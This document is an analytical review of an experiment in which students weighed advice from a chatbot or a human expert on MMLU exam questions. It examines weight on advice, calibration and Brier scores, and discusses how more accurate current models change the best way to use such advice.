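Zhang looked for the missing effects among the questions that students answered voluntarily after the first 20, reasoning that these students were more engaged. When the advice came without reasons, the gap in favour of the chatbot was 0.14 larger on these questions than on the earlier ones (interval 0.01 to 0.27). This is weak evidence that boredom hid a real effect, because only 26 of the 118 students answered 25 questions or more, they chose to do so, and nobody had planned the comparison in advance. In the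 same analysis, reasons from a chatbot slightly raised the weight students gave its advice on the earlier questions but lowered it on the later ones, which engagement doesn't explain.

### Three figures for the average weight

The paper gives the mean weight on advice as 0.337, 0.367 and 0.237 in different places. The first comes from a table covering all 2,828 answers. The second comes from an analysis of the chatbot group alone and is consistent with the regression's estimates of about 0.36 for that group and 0.34 overall.

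The third, in the text of an appendix, fits neither. It may be the average shift in probability before division by the distance left to 100%. The average probability for the recommended option rose from 35.9% to 58.7%, a shift of 0.228, and counting negative shifts as zero would raise this a little. Whatever the explanation, 0.337 is the figure to compare with other experiments, and it is somewhat below the pooled average of 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues.

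None of these averages describes a typical response. Students gave the advice no weight on 40% of questions and a weight of 0.67 or more on another 25%. The median weight was 0.15.

### What predicted the weight

In an analysis Zhang had planned in advance, students gave 0.061 more weight to advice on subjects they had called uncomfortable than on subjects they had called comfortable (interval 0.022 to 0.101). This was sensible, because their first choices were right only 37.7% of the time on uncomfortable subjects and 46.4% on comfortable ones. But the difference in weight may not reflect any particular view of the advisor. It shrinks to 0.019 and is no longer significant in a later regression that also controls for the probability students first gave to the recommended option. Most of the difference seems to arise because students spread their probabilities more evenly on subjects they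 don't know.

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning that Zhang chose the analyses after registering the study.

Students in the chatbot group who had used a chatbot before put about 0.15 more weight on its advice than those who hadn't. Only about 20 students in the experiment had never used one, and perhaps half of them were in this group. People who think well of chatbots are also more likely to have tried one, so past use may not be what raised the weight.

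**Track record.** Zhang estimated the accuracy each student should expect from the advisor, given the feedback so far, as (0.5 + number right)/(1 + number seen). This gives 75% for an advisor who had been right four times out of five and 42% for one who had been right twice out of five. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with 0.060 more weight on the chatbot's advice and 0.051 more on the expert's. A student whose chatbot had been right four times out of five would therefore give its advice about 0.20 more weight than a student whose chatbot had been right twice.

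This evidence is better than the evidence on past use, because the questions came in random order and a good or bad start was therefore luck. Students still seem to have reacted too little. Someone who knows nothing about a question should put the advisor's accuracy on the recommended option, which means raising the weight by 0.13 for every ten points, about twice what these students did. (The formula is only a guess at what they believed, and errors in it would make their reaction look weaker than it was.)

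The abstract describes the effects of past use and track record as stronger when the advisor is a chatbot. The estimates are larger for the chatbot, but the difference between the labels is not significant for either effect. With about 60 people in each group, a large effect in one and a smaller effect in the other can easily arise by chance.

**Right and wrong advice.** In a simple comparison, students gave right advice only 0.013 more weight than wrong advice, which could be chance. Zhang suspected that this comparison was misleading, because right advice is more often the answer a student already favours, and the weight depends on where the student starts. In the data it was highest when the student had first put about 39% on the recommended option, and it was lower at both ends. (A Bayesian's weight would keep rising with the prior. Part of the fall at the top may be an artefact, since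 the paper lists a weight even for answers that began at 100%, where the formula divides by zero.)

After adjustment for the starting probability, students who saw no reasons gave correct advice 0.018 more weight than wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. For students who saw reasons, the gap was 0.051 larger (standard error 0.025), or about 0.07 in total. Zhang concludes that written reasons helped students recognise correct advice. Students who saw reasons also spent about 2.5 seconds longer on their final answers, which suggests that at least some of them read the reasons.

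This pattern is what a selective effect should produce, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval, from 0.002 to 0.100, barely excludes zero, and it comes from one of more than a dozen regressions. When Zhang added the time students spent on their final answers to the regression, the estimate fell to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant. Even if the gap of 0.07 is real, it is much smaller than the one on the married puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem, probably because readers have less to check in exam questions on history or nutrition.

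### Where the students lost points

Advice raised the students' accuracy from 42.1% to 57%, counting the option with the highest probability as a student's answer. Copying the advisor every time would have raised it to 63.9%, so the students got about two thirds of the improvement they would have got by copying.

Zhang also found the single weight that would have given the chatbot group the best average Brier score if applied to every question. It was 0.61, while the group's actual average weight was 0.367. Zhang concludes that students should have trusted ChatGPT more.

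Its own scores suggest that this is only part of the problem.

| How students in the chatbot group use the advice | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| As they actually did | 0.673 |
| The same average weight, 0.367, on every question | 0.588 |
| The best fixed weight, 0.61, on every question | 0.556 |

By these figures, students would have gained 0.085 by being consistent and a further 0.032 by also raising the weight, so their low average weight accounts for only about a quarter of the loss.

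The middle figure may be too low. With a fixed weight, the Brier score follows a parabola as the weight changes. At a weight of 1, the score should be about 0.72, because a student who is always certain of the advice scores 2 on the 36.1% of questions where it is wrong. A parabola that passes through this value and has its lowest point at 0.61 gives a score of about 0.62 at a weight of 0.367, so the low average weight would account for about half of the loss. This assumes that the advice was as accurate for the chatbot group as for everyone. On either calculation, a large part of the loss came from how students varied the weight.

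The students tended to adjust the other three options carelessly, for instance by dropping a modest probability to zero when the advisor recommended something else. Reducing the three in proportion would have improved the score from 0.674 to 0.634. The larger problem was that they tended to ignore the advice or accept it completely. When Zhang corrected for both problems, the best policy was to replace each student's chosen weights with the group average, so the students' decisions about when to trust the advisor did not, on balance, improve their scores.

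The students' confidence shows the same pattern. Zhang sorted their final probabilities for the recommended option into ten bands and compared each band's average with how often the advice was right. The typical gap was 20 percentage points, and it did not shrink noticeably over the session despite the feedback. When students ended with 10% or less on the recommended option, it was right 42% of the time (interval 29 to 56%). Their average confidence in the advice was 58.7%, only about five points below its accuracy, but they trusted it too much on some questions and far too little on others.

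Some of these mistakes depended on the subject. In the chatbot group, students' average confidence in the advice was too high for elementary mathematics and too low for ten other subjects. In general, they expected too much of the model in procedural subjects such as mathematics and physics, and too little in social sciences such as government and geography. Language models of that period were often better at recalling facts than at calculating, although it is natural to assume the opposite of a computer.

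If students had applied the optimal weight of 0.61, their average confidence in the recommended option would have been about 75%, well above the advice's accuracy. The optimal weight is this high because it also corrects for students' overconfidence in their first answers by taking probability away from those answers. A student who ignored the questions and always put 64% on the recommended option and 12% on each of the others would have scored about 0.55, as good as the best fixed weight. Better-calibrated students could have beaten this score by combining what they knew with the advice.

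### What more accurate models change

An advisor that is wrong on 36% of these questions is far less accurate than current models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Human experts are estimated to score 89.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports 94.0% on a version of the test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo.

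Scores can't rise much above that. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, so some of the answers still marked wrong are probably right. Many developers have stopped using the test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 was released with an MMLU score.

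The advisor's error rate has fallen to about a sixth of what it was, though the comparison is rough because the scores cover all 57 subjects and Zhang used only 25. The table shows how this changes the best response under Bayes' rule if the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the student's and fall equally often on each wrong option.

| Prior for the recommended option | Posterior if the advisor is right 63.9% of the time | Weight | Posterior if the advisor is right 94% of the time | Weight |
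|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.08 | 49% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.30 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 25% | 64% | 0.52 | 94% | 0.92 |
| 60% | 89% | 0.72 | 99% | 0.97 |

For a student with no idea of the answer, the best weight rises from 0.52 with the 2023 advisor to 0.92 with a current model. The change is even greater for a student who disagrees with the advice. One who had put only 2% on the recommended option was right to stay sceptical of the 2023 advisor, but should end up close to even odds after advice from a current model. Students as overconfident as these should move further still, because the options they give 2% are correct more often than 2% of the time. A student who kept to an average weight of about 0.34 would now lose most of the benefit of the advice.

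The accuracy of the advice also changes how explanations can help. When advice was wrong 36% of the time, a student who spotted and corrected every mistake would have scored 36 points higher than one who copied everything. On these questions, the same skill would now add at most six points, and an explanation that only makes students more willing to accept the advice will nearly always help them.

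That holds for exam questions of this kind, but not for everything people ask a model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the best model scored only between 43% and 64% on Frontier-Bench, a newer and harder test. Zhang's advisor was right about as often. A student who learned from textbook questions to accept all of a model's advice would accept many wrong answers on problems that hard.

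### Later studies

Zhang's students all attended one university, and ChatGPT was new to everyone, so the estimates may not hold for people who have used chatbots for years. Two later studies are relevant to parts of the result, but neither repeats the design.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influences what people think is right whether or not it gives reasons. This is consistent with the small and uncertain effect of reasons on the average weight given to advice. The study can't test the more interesting exploratory finding, that reasons help people recognise correct advice, because moral dilemmas have no established correct answers.

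Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) also used MMLU questions in *ChatBench*, but let people talk to the model. For their main study, they recruited 650 online workers and paid them a bonus of ten cents for each right answer. The workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Zhang's students also ended up between their own accuracy and their advisor's.

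People benefited surprisingly little from having a better advisor. Working alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than those with Llama. Among people who first had to answer on their own, as in a judge-advisor experiment, the difference was 5 points. The weight people gave the advice may not be the only cause, because they had to put the question to the chatbot themselves, and some left out part of it. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the smaller gap to people catching some of the models' mistakes, of which Llama made more.
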